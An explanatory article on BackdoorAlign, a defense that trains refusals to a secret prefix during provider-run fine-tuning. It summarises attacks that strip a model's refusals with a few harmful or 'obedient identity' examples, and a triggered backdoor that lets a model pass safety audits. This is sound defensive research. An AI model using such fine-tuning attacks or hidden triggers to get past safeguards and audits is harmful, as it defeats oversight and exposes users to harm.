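# BackdoorAlign: safety examples with a hidden prefix in provider-run fine-tuning

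## How customer fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals

BackdoorAlign is a method for preserving a language model's refusals when its provider fine-tunes it on a customer's data. In *BackdoorAlign*, a paper for the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference, Wang, Li and colleagues proposed that the provider add a few refusal examples to the customer's data, each containing a secret string of tokens (word fragments the model reads), and place the same string before every later query. The method addresses a problem that researchers documented in 2023, and its mechanism is adapted from a known kind of attack.

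Before release, developers train their models to decline requests for help with fraud, malware, violence and the like. They use instruction tuning, which trains a model on sample requests with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains it on people's judgments of its answers. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than in a separate component, so further training can change it.

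### What the customer sends and what the provider controls

A chat model reads a conversation in labelled parts. The system prompt holds standing instructions, such as to summarize dialogues. The user turn holds the person's message, and the assistant turn holds the model's answer. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data. Each example in that data has the same parts, but the author of the data writes the assistant turn.

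Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights so that the written answers become more probable. Let example *i* consist of a system prompt *s*, a user message *u* and an answer *a*, let θ stand for the weights at the start and Δθ for the change to them. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective over *m* examples as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\big(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\ \theta + \Delta\theta\big)$$

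The term −log *p* is near zero when the model would have given the answer anyway and large when it would almost never have given it. A well-aligned model almost never complies with a dangerous request, so training on an answer that does comply pushes hard against the refusals that alignment put in place. Only the answer counts toward the sum. The system prompt and the question are conditions, so the model learns to produce this answer after this kind of input. The objective has no term that preserves refusals missing from the customer's data.

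In provider-run fine-tuning, the customer has no direct access to the model's weights. Customers update the model with their own data through an API, an interface for sending requests from one program to another, according to a 2024 policy brief by Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. On OpenAI's service, the customer names a base model, supplies a dataset and gets back the name of a new model (OpenAI, *Create fine-tuning job* reference page). When Qi and colleagues used the service in 2023, the only training setting they could change was the number of epochs, or passes through the data.

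The provider runs the training, keeps the weights, and computes the answers to all later queries, so it can add training examples that the customer never sees and put text in front of each query before the model reads it. The customer controls the uploaded data and can send any query. A defense that relies on the provider's additions doesn't work when someone downloads an open model and trains it themselves, because they control both the training and what the model reads.

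### What ten examples did in 2023

Qi and colleagues (ICLR 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API and Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, on their own. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions that they wrote or collected, thirty for each of eleven categories in OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. Their main measure, the harmfulness rate, is the share of answers that received the worst grade.

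The first attack fine-tunes a model on harmful questions paired with harmful answers. Training on ten such pairs for five epochs, for less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the same ten pairs raised the rate from 0.3% to 50% in five weight updates. The training questions did not overlap with the test questions, so the models had generalized from ten cases to a broad willingness to comply. They also stayed useful. After training on a hundred harmful pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general chat ability, fell only from 8.00 to 7.46.

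The second attack shows the limits of filtering uploaded data, because its training examples contain nothing overtly harmful. In ten handwritten conversations, the model takes on a new identity defined by obedience and carries out innocent requests in that role. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 grader flagged any of them, yet after ten epochs GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the worst grade to 87.3% of the harmful instructions. The attack took longer to work than the first, with a rate of only 7.3% after three epochs. The test questions used the same system prompt as the training data and addressed the model in its new role, so the results apply to those conditions, which an attacker would also use.

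Third, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the customer means no harm. Both models' refusals weakened after one epoch of fine-tuning on either Alpaca or Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful pairs, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
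| 100 harmful pairs, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient identity" examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, and Qi and colleagues kept that prompt the same before and after training.

"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" offers two explanations for why harmless training data can weaken refusals, without deciding between them. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. The other is a tension between being helpful and being harmless, since data in which every request gets a willing answer may make the model more willing in general. Higher learning rates and smaller batches mostly weakened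 refusals further, while more epochs did not. Across the harmless datasets, malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning lost more protection than other categories, perhaps because the original safety training had covered them less well.

Accidental loss of refusals is much smaller than the loss an attacker can cause, but it is harder to notice. Qi and colleagues give the example of a tutoring chatbot for high school students, whose maker trusts the base model's safety and never checks it again. The term "harmful fine-tuning" covers both deliberate and accidental cases.

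### Counting refusals

Most of the evidence on BackdoorAlign comes from two inexact measures. The cheaper one is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test questions whose answer contains no phrase from a fixed list of refusal phrases. Wang and colleagues used a list of 29 entries, which includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" but also "illegal", "OpenAI" and "Hello!". A program checks each answer only for these strings.

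Checking answers against a list of refusal phrases can pass harmful answers as safe and count harmless ones as successful attacks. In one case that Qi and colleagues examined, a fine-tuned model gave instructions for attacking a website and ended with a disclaimer that such attacks are illegal and unethical. The disclaimer matched the phrase list, so the answer was counted as safe. In another case, the model was asked for a forum post to lure gamblers with a system that always wins. It wrote a post about responsible gambling instead, but the answer was scored as a successful attack because it contained none of the listed phrases.

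Matching answers against a list of refusal phrases can understate a serious attack and overstate a mild drift. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on ten harmful examples, phrase matching (with a longer list than Wang and colleagues later used) counted 77.0% of its answers as non-refusals, while GPT-4 gave 88.8% the worst grade. After one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca, the order reversed, with 44.6% by phrase matching and 31.8% by grade. Part of the second gap arises because answers graded 3 or 4 are not refusals either, but only the worst grade counts toward the 31.8%.

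Lists of refusal phrases also become outdated as models change. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found that 72% of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals were identical. Its standard wording, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request", matches two entries on the list of Wang and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B's standard refusal, "I can't fulfill that request", matches none, because the list has "I cannot" but only two particular phrases with "I can't". A flat refusal from that model would therefore count as a successful attack. Newer models vary their wording more and give reasons, so an ASR measured on one generation of models does not carry over to the next unless someone has revised the list.

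The second measure, the harmfulness score, is an average of grades from GPT-4. For each answer, GPT-4 receives the provider's usage policy, the question, the answer and a set of grading rules, and returns a number from 1 (the model declines or steers toward something permitted) to 5 (it complies fully). Because GPT-4 grades the answer together with the question, it can catch harmful answers that a phrase list would miss, such as a reassuring "it's okay" to someone who asks whether a one-year-old can stay home alone for a few hours.

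To check the grader, four of the paper's authors graded 400 answers by hand. Agreement on the exact grade was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.539, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When they reduced the grades to harmful or not harmful, kappa rose to 0.792. This is good enough to trust large differences in scores, but not to read much into small ones. An average score of 3 can also mean either that every answer was half-compliant or that half the answers were refusals and half were full compliance. The grades also leave out how much damage an answer could do, a limit that Qi and colleagues acknowledged.

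### Fine-tuning services in 2026

OpenAI has since tightened its fine-tuning service and then begun to close it. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that by October 2025 the company rejected an entire job if its filters flagged one example, and audited models after training. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had never used fine-tuning, and on July 2 it cut off those that had not queried a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. OpenAI described this as "winding down" the API and platform in a customer notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

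Fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set October 23, 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model in the 2023 attacks, and for the remaining versions of GPT-4. The original experiments on OpenAI's models are hard to repeat because both the model and its grader are being retired. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 follow on January 14, 2027.

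In January 2024, Stanford HAI listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered customer fine-tuning or had announced plans to. The list is too old to establish what the companies other than OpenAI sell in 2026. Whether fine-tuning will weaken a model's refusals remains an open question for any company that trains on customers' data and also answers their queries.

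The weakness persists in models released since 2023, at least open ones. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ten harmful examples were again enough to break the refusals of Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen-14B. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were between 0.72 and 0.79 on three sets of harmful questions, and the larger, more capable Qwen model was no more resistant. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, confirmed that fine-tuning on purely harmless samples could also accidentally weaken safety in instruction-tuned models. It also found that attack success depended heavily on the model. These results make it likely that commercial models share the weakness. But the tested models are small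 compared with those the large providers sell in 2026, so the results don't show how severe the weakness is in commercial models or how well filters and audits make up for it.

### Adding refusals to the customer's data

A provider that controls training can counter the loss of refusals with plain safety mixing, which adds harmful questions answered with refusals to the customer's data. Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that it made the fine-tuned model safer every time, but never as safe as the original.

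The model's harmfulness rate was 1.8% before fine-tuning and 91.8% after fine-tuning on a hundred harmful pairs. Adding ten refusals to those pairs lowered the rate to 72.1%, adding fifty lowered it to 26.4%, and adding a hundred lowered it to 23.0%. Ten refusals were more effective when added to the ten identity examples, lowering the rate from 87.3% to 13.0%. On Alpaca, 250 refusals lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but 1,000 refusals lowered it no further, to 22.1%.

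Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a hundred harmful examples mixed with different numbers of plain refusals, to measure how many refusals full recovery would take. The attack success rate (ASR) was 3.27% before the attack. After fine-tuning, it was 34.91% with eleven plain refusals in the mix, 33.09% with a hundred, 9.82% with two hundred and 4.73% with three hundred. With eleven refusals that included the hidden prefix, it was 3.64%.

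Wang and colleagues call plain mixing inefficient because it adds three refusals for every harmful example. Training on three hundred short examples takes little time; one epoch over the hundred harmful ones took them about sixteen seconds on a single graphics processor. But the ratio makes for a large addition to a customer's dataset, and the provider does not know how many harmful examples an upload contains, or whether it contains any. A provider that plans for the worst would add many refusals to ordinary customers' jobs, which could reduce the performance those customers are paying for. Qi and colleagues did not measure that trade-off, so the size of the risk is uncertain.

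### Backdoors

The idea that a few examples could have the same effect as hundreds comes from research on attacks. A backdoor is a behavior trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose a program is trained to sort film reviews into positive and negative. An attacker with access to its training data adds some reviews that contain a made-up word and labels them all positive, whatever they say. The trained program calls any review with that word positive but sorts ordinary reviews correctly, so an owner who tests it on ordinary reviews doesn't notice the backdoor.

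Attackers need very little poisoned data for this, typically about 1% of the training set according to Wang and colleagues. Besides single words, researchers have used long text templates, topics, and cues in another language as triggers, according to Li and colleagues, who suggest thinking of a trigger as a kind of condition on the input.

While studying safety audits, Qi and colleagues showed on GPT-3.5 Turbo that language models are easy to backdoor. They fine-tuned the model on a hundred harmful question-and-answer pairs whose questions contained a short nonsense phrase, along with a hundred ordinary refusals without the phrase. The resulting model had a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on plain harmful questions and 63.3% when the phrase was added to the same questions. A safety audit that tested the model without the phrase would have passed it. Wang and colleagues reversed this arrangement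 by giving the provider a trigger that makes the model refuse.

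## How the hidden prefix is built, trained in and used

The provider uses the hidden prefix, its secret string of tokens, first in training and then in every live query.

### Assembling the training set

The customer uploads a dataset *D* of *N* examples, each with a system prompt $s_i$, a user message $u_i$ and an answer $a_i$. The provider does not change these examples. In Wang and colleagues' standard test, *D* is an extreme case, consisting of a hundred harmful questions with answers that comply. Each example has the same system prompt, which tells the model to be helpful and always do as users ask.

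The provider then prepares a much smaller set of harmful questions with refusals as their answers. Wang and colleagues took eleven questions from Qi and colleagues' benchmark, one for each category of harm, and had the original Llama-2-7B-Chat write the refusals. A provider could likewise have its own model write them before the customer's data weakens it, so people would only have to pick the questions.

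*Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), another version of the same paper, includes one of the milder safety examples. The user asks for a nasty insult, and the assistant apologizes, explains at some length why it won't supply one and offers positive descriptions instead.

Each safety example gets the same system prompt as the customer's examples. If the provider wrote a different one, the model could learn to refuse under the provider's wording and comply under the customer's, which is the wording that live queries are likely to contain. The provider then joins the hidden prefix, *s*, to the front of that system prompt. Wang and colleagues write the joined text as $s \| s_i$, where the double bar means that one string follows directly after the other. The finished safety set is

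$$D_{\text{secret}} = \{(s \| s_i,\ u_i,\ a_i)\}_{i=N+1}^{M}$$

The prefix *s* is one fixed string shared by all the safety examples, while $s_i$ is the ordinary system prompt of example *i*. The safety examples are numbered after the customer's *N* examples, so *M* is the size of the combined set and *M* − *N* is the number of safety examples. With 100 customer examples and 11 safety examples, *N* is 100 and *M* is 111.

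The table shows how the pieces fit together in that case. HIDDEN PREFIX stands for the 150 random tokens.

| Part | Customer example (100 of these) | Prefixed safety example (11 of these) | Live query after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "You are a helpful assistant. Make sure you always execute users' instructions." | HIDDEN PREFIX, then the same two sentences | HIDDEN PREFIX, then whatever system prompt the customer sends |
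| User message | A harmful question | A harmful question from one of the eleven categories | Any message |
| Answer | Complies | Refuses | The model writes it |

In practice, a customer may use dozens of system prompts, or none, and the provider then has to decide which ones to copy into the eleven safety examples. Wang and colleagues' experiments offer little guidance on that choice because each dataset they built has a single system prompt.

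### The training objective

Fine-tuning runs on the two sets together. The objective, equation 3 in the paper, is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_\theta(a_i \mid s_i, u_i)\ +\ \sum_{i=N+1}^{M} -\log p_\theta(a_i \mid s \| s_i, u_i)$$

Here θ stands for the weights as they change during training, which the earlier fine-tuning objective wrote as θ + Δθ.

The model produces an answer one token at a time, so the −log *p* of an answer is the sum of the −log *p* of each token. A token that the model would have chosen with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

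The left-hand sum is the customer's fine-tuning objective, unchanged by the defense. In the worked case, it pushes the model toward complying with a hundred harmful questions. No other term directly opposes this, so BackdoorAlign lets the model learn the harmful behavior. The right-hand sum pushes the model toward refusing eleven harmful questions when the system prompt begins with *s*. Both sums are small for a model that complies without the prefix and refuses with it.

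Wang and colleagues' conference slides also give the objective for plain safety mixing, which differs only in that the right-hand sum has $s_i$ where BackdoorAlign has $s \| s_i$. Under plain mixing, a hundred compliant answers and eleven refusals all follow the same system prompt, so the training data contains conflicting examples of how to answer a harmful question. The same thing would happen if the provider also put the prefix on the customer's examples, because the harmful ones would train the model to comply after the prefix. The provider therefore has to leave the customer's data unchanged.

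Because only the answers count toward the objective, training never rewards the model for writing the prefix out.

Every example has equal weight in the objective, whichever set it comes from. Eleven safety examples make up about 10% of the combined data when the customer uploads a hundred examples, and about 1% when they upload a thousand. To give refusals more weight, the provider would have to add more safety examples or repeat the ones it has.

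An alternative is to build the weight into the objective. *Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for useful backdoors, adds the average loss over ordinary examples to λ times the average loss over examples with a trigger. With λ set to 1, eleven examples with the trigger would together carry as much weight as a thousand ordinary ones. The triggers are short, readable tags in the system prompt, such as one that names a safety mode. Readable tags suit a control that people are meant to inspect, but they would suit BackdoorAlign badly, because there the person who writes most of the training data may be the attacker.

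Wang and colleagues trained all of Llama-2-7B-Chat's weights on their own hardware. For GPT-3.5 Turbo they had access only to OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, so they uploaded both the provider's and the customer's examples themselves and trained for five epochs.

### Adding the prefix to live queries

When the fine-tuned model is in use, the provider puts the prefix before the system prompt of every query and so doesn't need a filter to detect harmful ones. But the model must still answer harmless queries normally, even though the prefix appeared in training only with refusals. Wang and colleagues found that it did so with little or no loss on their benchmarks.

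The customer's own task has the same mismatch. If the customer wants a model that summarizes dialogues, the model is fine-tuned to summarize without the prefix but always summarizes with it after deployment.

Both the training and the prefix at inference matter. Wang and colleagues found much weaker refusals when they left out either one.

The provider has to store the prefix with each fine-tuned model, because those weights respond to that particular string. Changing the prefix means training again. If a customer fine-tunes a model further, the provider has to add the prefixed safety examples to the new data. Li and Kim (2026) did this when they continued fine-tuning a protected model in *Position*, an independent test of three defenses and access controls that rely on triggers. They call the defense SafeTrigger and rebuilt it from the original description, with a hundred harmful examples,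 eleven safety examples and a random prefix.

A provider could use one prefix for all its customers or draw a new one for each job. Wang and colleagues used one default string in nearly all their experiments, which is reasonable for research. For a service, a new string for each job seems better, because a leak would expose one customer's model instead of all of them. It requires no extra training and makes little difference to running costs, since models with different weights can't share stored computations anyway.

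### Choosing the prefix

Wang and colleagues say the prefix should not change the meaning of the input and should be hard for users to guess.

The prefix goes at the very start of the system prompt, mostly so that it doesn't change the meaning of what follows. In the middle of a customer's instructions or a user's question, a string of nonsense could break up a sentence or look like part of the text the model has been asked to summarize.

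The prefix must be hard for customers to guess. Wang and colleagues give "You are a helpful assistant" as an example of a bad prefix, because a customer could guess it and use the training data to break its link with refusals. The sentence is also such a common opening that customers' data will often contain it even without an attack. All hundred harmful examples in the standard test begin with it, so if it were the prefix, the upload would train the model to comply with harmful requests when the prefix is present, which is when the provider wants refusals.

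Random tokens avoid both problems. The paper's default prefix mixes English words with fragments from other languages and scripts, and has no meaning as a whole. Such a string would look suspicious in text that other people read, which is a problem for an attacker who has to hide a trigger there. Customers never see the provider's prefix, so it doesn't matter if it looks strange. Wang and colleagues printed their default prefix in an appendix, so a provider would need to generate its own.

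Random prefixes also worked slightly better than readable ones. Wang and colleagues compared their 150 random tokens with two ordinary safety prompts on Llama-2-7B-Chat. One was Llama 2's default system prompt, which asks for helpful, respectful and honest answers without harmful content. The other was a prompt of about 150 tokens that GPT-4 wrote for the same purpose. The attack success rate was 3.64% with the random tokens, 7.64% with the Llama 2 prompt and 7.27% with GPT-4's prompt.

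The test had 275 questions, so these rates amount to 10, 21 and 20 answers that the phrase list did not count as refusals. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model picks up random tokens as a trigger more easily because they are unlike normal text. This is plausible, but a gap of ten or eleven answers is small, and the paper has no error bars because repeated fine-tuning would have been too expensive. Training on eleven plain refusals without any prefix left 96 such answers, so a readable prefix still gave most of the protection. The better reason to prefer random tokens is that customers can't guess them.

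Prefix length had a clearer effect. Wang and colleagues tried prefixes of 10, 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 random tokens, averaging the ASR over five different prefixes at each length to reduce the influence of any one string. The average fell as the prefix grew and levelled off at about 150 tokens. They chose 150 because a longer prefix requires more computation at inference.

Ten tokens would be enough to keep the prefix secret, since Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ strings of that length, far too many for a customer to try. The other 140 tokens make the refusals more reliable. A provider with a different model would have to repeat the length test to learn whether 150 tokens are too few or more than it needs.

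There is some evidence that these patterns hold for newer models. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2025), a study of triggers for a different behavior in open reasoning models, random strings worked slightly better than a readable phrase, and longer strings generally worked better than shorter ones.

### Choosing the safety examples

Wang and colleagues set aside 55 of the benchmark's 330 harmful questions, five from each category, as a pool for safety examples, and tested the fine-tuned models on the other 275. They then compared three ways of finding eleven questions.

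By default, BackdoorAlign takes one question per category from the pool. The simplest alternative is to draw eleven at random from the same pool. The last method has Llama-2-7B-Chat write the questions. Because an aligned model tends to refuse such a request, this method first fine-tunes the model on harmful data to remove its refusals, then gives it an example question from each category to work from.

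| Safety examples and prefix | ASR | Answers not counted as refusals, of 275 |
|---|---|---|
| One question per category, random prefix | 3.64% | 10 |
| One question per category, Llama 2's default prompt as prefix | 7.64% | 21 |
| One question per category, GPT-4's safety prompt as prefix | 7.27% | 20 |
| Eleven random questions from the pool, random prefix | 7.64% | 21 |
| Eleven questions written by a model, random prefix | 20.73% | 57 |
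| One question per category, no prefix (plain safety mixing) | 34.91% | 96 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the examples should cover a broad range of harm categories. The comparison with the random draw fits that conclusion, since eleven random questions from this pool would on average miss three or four of the eleven categories. But coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the model-written questions did far worse than the random ones even though the model had an example from every category as a guide. The model may have written questions that were vaguer, more repetitive or less like those in the test.

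The pool and the test questions come from the same benchmark and share its categories and presumably much of its style. The 3.64% therefore measures how well eleven examples protect against questions that resemble them. A provider doesn't know which harmful questions its customers will ask, and its own safety examples may differ from those questions about as much as the model-written examples differed from the test questions. On this evidence, choosing the eleven examples carefully matters at least as much as the wording of the prefix.

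None of these choices had much effect on general ability. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, accuracy stayed between 50.5% and 51.9% for every prefix and every selection method.

### What training costs

The safety examples add little training time. On a single A100 GPU, an epoch for Llama-2-7B-Chat took 16.40 seconds with the hundred harmful examples alone and 18.77 seconds with the eleven prefixed safety examples added. Time rose by 14% for 11% more examples, possibly because each safety example contains 150 extra tokens and often a long refusal.

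The added training time is nearly fixed, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as customers upload more data. For a thousand examples of similar length, 2.37 seconds would add about 1.4% to an epoch. Li and Kim say the method needs little extra computation and that the safety examples make up less than 1% of the training data, but in their own test they were 11 of 111 examples, or 10%. The share drops below 1% only when the customer uploads about 1,100 examples or more.

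### What each query costs

The prefix also adds 150 input tokens to every query for as long as the model is in use. Wang and colleagues mention this overhead as the reason not to make the prefix longer, but they don't calculate its size, which depends on the lengths of the query and the reply.

The prefix increases the input a lot for short queries. A message and system prompt totaling 50 tokens grow to 200, while a 10,000-token document grows by only 1.5%. Providers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, so the total bill rises by a smaller percentage when answers are long. The estimates below assume that a written token costs four times as much as a token the model reads, though this ratio varies between providers.

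| Query | Input tokens without prefix | Answer tokens | Increase in input | Increase in total cost | Increase in total cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a short message into a category | 50 | 5 | 300% | 214% | 21% |
| Short question | 50 | 200 | 300% | 18% | 1.8% |
| Question with detailed instructions | 500 | 200 | 30% | 12% | 1.2% |
| Summary of a few pages | 2,000 | 500 | 7.5% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
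| Summary of a long document | 10,000 | 500 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The first row is a problem because companies often fine-tune small models for jobs like sorting messages, where both the input and the answer are a few words long. The prefix would triple the cost of these queries.

The last column assumes prompt caching, in which the provider stores part of the model's work on a prompt and reuses it. A language model's computations for each token in a prompt depend only on that token and the ones before it. When two queries begin with the same text, the provider therefore has to do the computations for that part only once. The table assumes that reading a stored token costs a tenth as much as reading a new one.

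The hidden prefix is easy to cache because it comes first and never changes. The provider can compute the cache when training ends and keep it. For a model the size of Llama-2-7B, the cache takes about 0.5 MB per token at the usual 16-bit precision, or roughly 79 MB for the whole prefix. The customer's system prompt can still be cached too, since it follows the same text each time.

Caching is limited because the stored computations depend on the model's weights, so each fine-tuned model needs its own copy even if the provider uses the same prefix for everyone. Copies for ten thousand fine-tuned models of that size would take up about 790 GB. That is practical to keep on disk but not in the fast memory of a graphics processor, so a model that gets one query an hour would probably have to reload or recompute its prefix each time. Recomputing 150 tokens is quick, and a model with so few queries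 would use little computation in total.

Even with caching, the 150-token prefix takes up 3.7% of Llama 2's 4,096-token context window, though its share is negligible in newer models that accept hundreds of thousands of tokens. A provider that wants to keep the prefix secret also has to leave those 150 tokens out of the usage figures it reports to the customer, so it has to absorb their cost or build it into the price.

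BackdoorAlign needed eleven refusals where plain safety mixing needed three hundred, but its prefix adds tokens to every query, so it may not be more efficient overall. If each of the 289 additional refusals is 250 tokens long and training runs for five epochs, plain mixing adds about 361,000 training tokens. BackdoorAlign's prefix adds as many tokens in about 2,400 queries. Training on a token takes more computation than reading it, perhaps three times as much, which would raise the break-even point to about 7,200 queries. Caching the prefix would raise it further, to around 72,000. A busy product could pass any of these figures within days.

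BackdoorAlign needs fewer safety examples, but it saves computation only for models that get little use. Its stronger advantage is that the safety examples barely dilute the customer's data.

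## Why a few examples can be enough

Wang and colleagues found that 11 refusals with the hidden prefix protected Llama-2-7B-Chat slightly better than 300 plain ones. Increasing the number of plain refusals from 11 to 100 barely changed the result, and most of the improvement came between 100 and 200.

Each of these results comes from a single trained model, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Wang and colleagues also didn't vary the number of examples they used with the prefix, so their data don't show whether five would be enough or whether fifty would work better.

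### A toy model of competing examples

A very simple model shows why the prefix could make such a difference. Suppose a language model can't tell harmful questions apart and refuses each of them with the same probability *p*. Its training data contain 100 answers that comply and 11 that refuse. Leaving aside the exact wording of the answers, the training objective becomes

$$L(p) = -100\log(1-p)\ -\ 11\log p$$

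The first term is smallest when *p* is 0 and the second when *p* is 1. The slope of their sum is 100/(1 − *p*) − 11/*p*, which is zero at *p* = 11/111, or about 10%. After enough training, this model refuses about a tenth of harmful questions and complies with the rest, matching the proportions in its training data. With *r* refusals, the best value of *p* is *r*/(100 + *r*), so 300 refusals give 75%, and reaching 95% would take 1,900.

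Now let the model see whether the hidden prefix is present. It can then have one refusal probability without the prefix, *p*₀, and another with it, *p*₁:

$$L(p_0, p_1) = -100\log(1-p_0)\ -\ 11\log p_1$$

Each group of examples now has its own number to adjust. Setting *p*₀ to 0 and *p*₁ to 1 fits all 111 examples with zero loss, whereas the best single *p* leaves a loss of about 36. The ratio of harmful examples to refusals no longer affects the best values, so *p*₁ would still be 1 if the customer uploaded twice as many harmful examples.

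In the toy model, one prefixed refusal would work as well as eleven. A real model needs more because it has to learn from the examples to associate the prefix with refusing, and to apply this to new questions. Given a single refusal about malware, it might learn to decline only that question.

The table compares the toy model's predictions with the measured rates.

| Refusals added to 100 harmful examples | ASR in the toy model | Measured ASR |
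|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94.91% |
| 11 plain | 90% | 34.91% |
| 100 plain | 50% | 33.09% |
| 200 plain | 33% | 9.82% |
| 300 plain | 25% | 4.73% |
| 11 prefixed, prefix also present in the test | 0% | 3.64% |

The toy model correctly predicts that the prefix helps a great deal, but it greatly underestimates how well plain mixing works. The main reason is that the toy model starts with no tendency to refuse, while Llama-2-7B-Chat already refuses almost every harmful question before fine-tuning.

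Counting the earlier safety training as *k* additional refusals, which would make the predicted ASR 100/(100 + *r* + *k*), doesn't work because each row of the table needs a different *k*. The measured rates imply a *k* of about 5 with no refusals in the data, about 175 with eleven plain refusals, and about 1,700 with three hundred. The earlier training therefore has almost no effect when the new data contain only harmful answers, but a large one when they contain even a few refusals. The refusals in the data seem to preserve an existing habit rather than add to a total.

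The toy model is crude in other ways. A real model can tell questions apart, so it can partly fit contradictory examples by memorizing them. Its training also stops well before the loss reaches its minimum. But the main point, that the prefix lets the model fit both groups of examples at once, doesn't depend on these details.

### Refusals the model already had

Because of its earlier safety training, an aligned model already answers ordinary questions normally and declines harmful ones before it is fine-tuned on the customer's data. The eleven examples only have to connect refusing to the prefix, and Wang and colleagues argue that a small amount of data is enough for that.

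They use the same reasoning to explain why the model doesn't start refusing everything once the prefix is in front of every query. The model never learned a link from harmless questions to refusals, and eleven examples with harmful questions are too few to create one. It would have to unlearn how to answer ordinary questions, which would take far more training.

The origin of the safety examples supports the first half of this explanation. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals itself, so it would already give them a fairly high probability at the start of training. The eleven examples would therefore contribute little to the training objective and barely change the weights at first. Once the harmful examples had made refusing less likely, the safety examples would counteract that change, but only for inputs with the prefix, and so preserve the model's existing behavior there. This account follows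 from the form of the objective, but Wang and colleagues did not report how the loss on the safety examples changed during training.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the customer's harmful examples may even strengthen the backdoor, because they show the model harmful questions without the prefix. If every harmful question in the data had the prefix and a refusal, the model could learn to refuse without relying on the prefix. With both groups in the data, the prefix helps predict whether the answer is a refusal.

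If the method works by reattaching refusals that already exist, it should need many more examples on a model that never had safety training. This prediction remains untested. Wang and colleagues say it is unclear whether their method could align a model from scratch, and they leave the question to later work.

### Taking the prefix away

Wang and colleagues tested whether the prefix itself makes the difference. They asked two models the test questions with and without the prefix. One model had been trained with eleven prefixed refusals, and the other with eleven refusals that had no prefix.

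| Training | Prefix in the test | ASR | Answers without a refusal phrase, of 275 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 prefixed refusals | Yes | 3.64% | 10 |
| 11 prefixed refusals | No | 26.18% | 72 |
| 11 plain refusals | Yes | 33.09% | 91 |
| 11 plain refusals | No | 34.91% | 96 |

The first two rows come from the same weights, so only the prefix can explain the difference between 10 and 72 answers. In the last two rows the prefix makes almost no difference, so 150 tokens of gibberish do not in general make models more cautious or too confused to comply. The model therefore learned during fine-tuning to respond to this particular string.

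The harmful behavior stays in the weights, as one would expect from the training objective. Without the prefix, the protected model failed to refuse eight times as often as the original model.

The second row doesn't fit the toy model, though. Under that model, ASR without the prefix should be 100%, because the eleven refusals should affect only prefixed inputs. The measured ASR was 26.18%, far below the 94.91% of the model with no defense. The number of answers without a refusal phrase fell from 261 with no defense to 72 after training on prefixed refusals, even when the test left out the prefix, and to 10 when the prefix was added at inference. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from refusals that had spread beyond the prefix.

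When tested without the prefix, the model trained on prefixed refusals did slightly better than the one trained on plain refusals, with 72 answers against 96. That gap could be chance, since each model was trained only once. But nothing in the data suggests that training with the prefix limited the refusals to prompts that include it.

Li and Kim, whose re-test found a similar safety gain, say the model learns a single decision, which is to answer safely if the trigger is present and unsafely if it is not. This is too simple to describe the 26.18% result, because the model still refused most harmful questions without the trigger. Li and Kim allow that the boundary between the two behaviors may be unclear, and the removal test suggests that it is very unclear when the trigger is absent.

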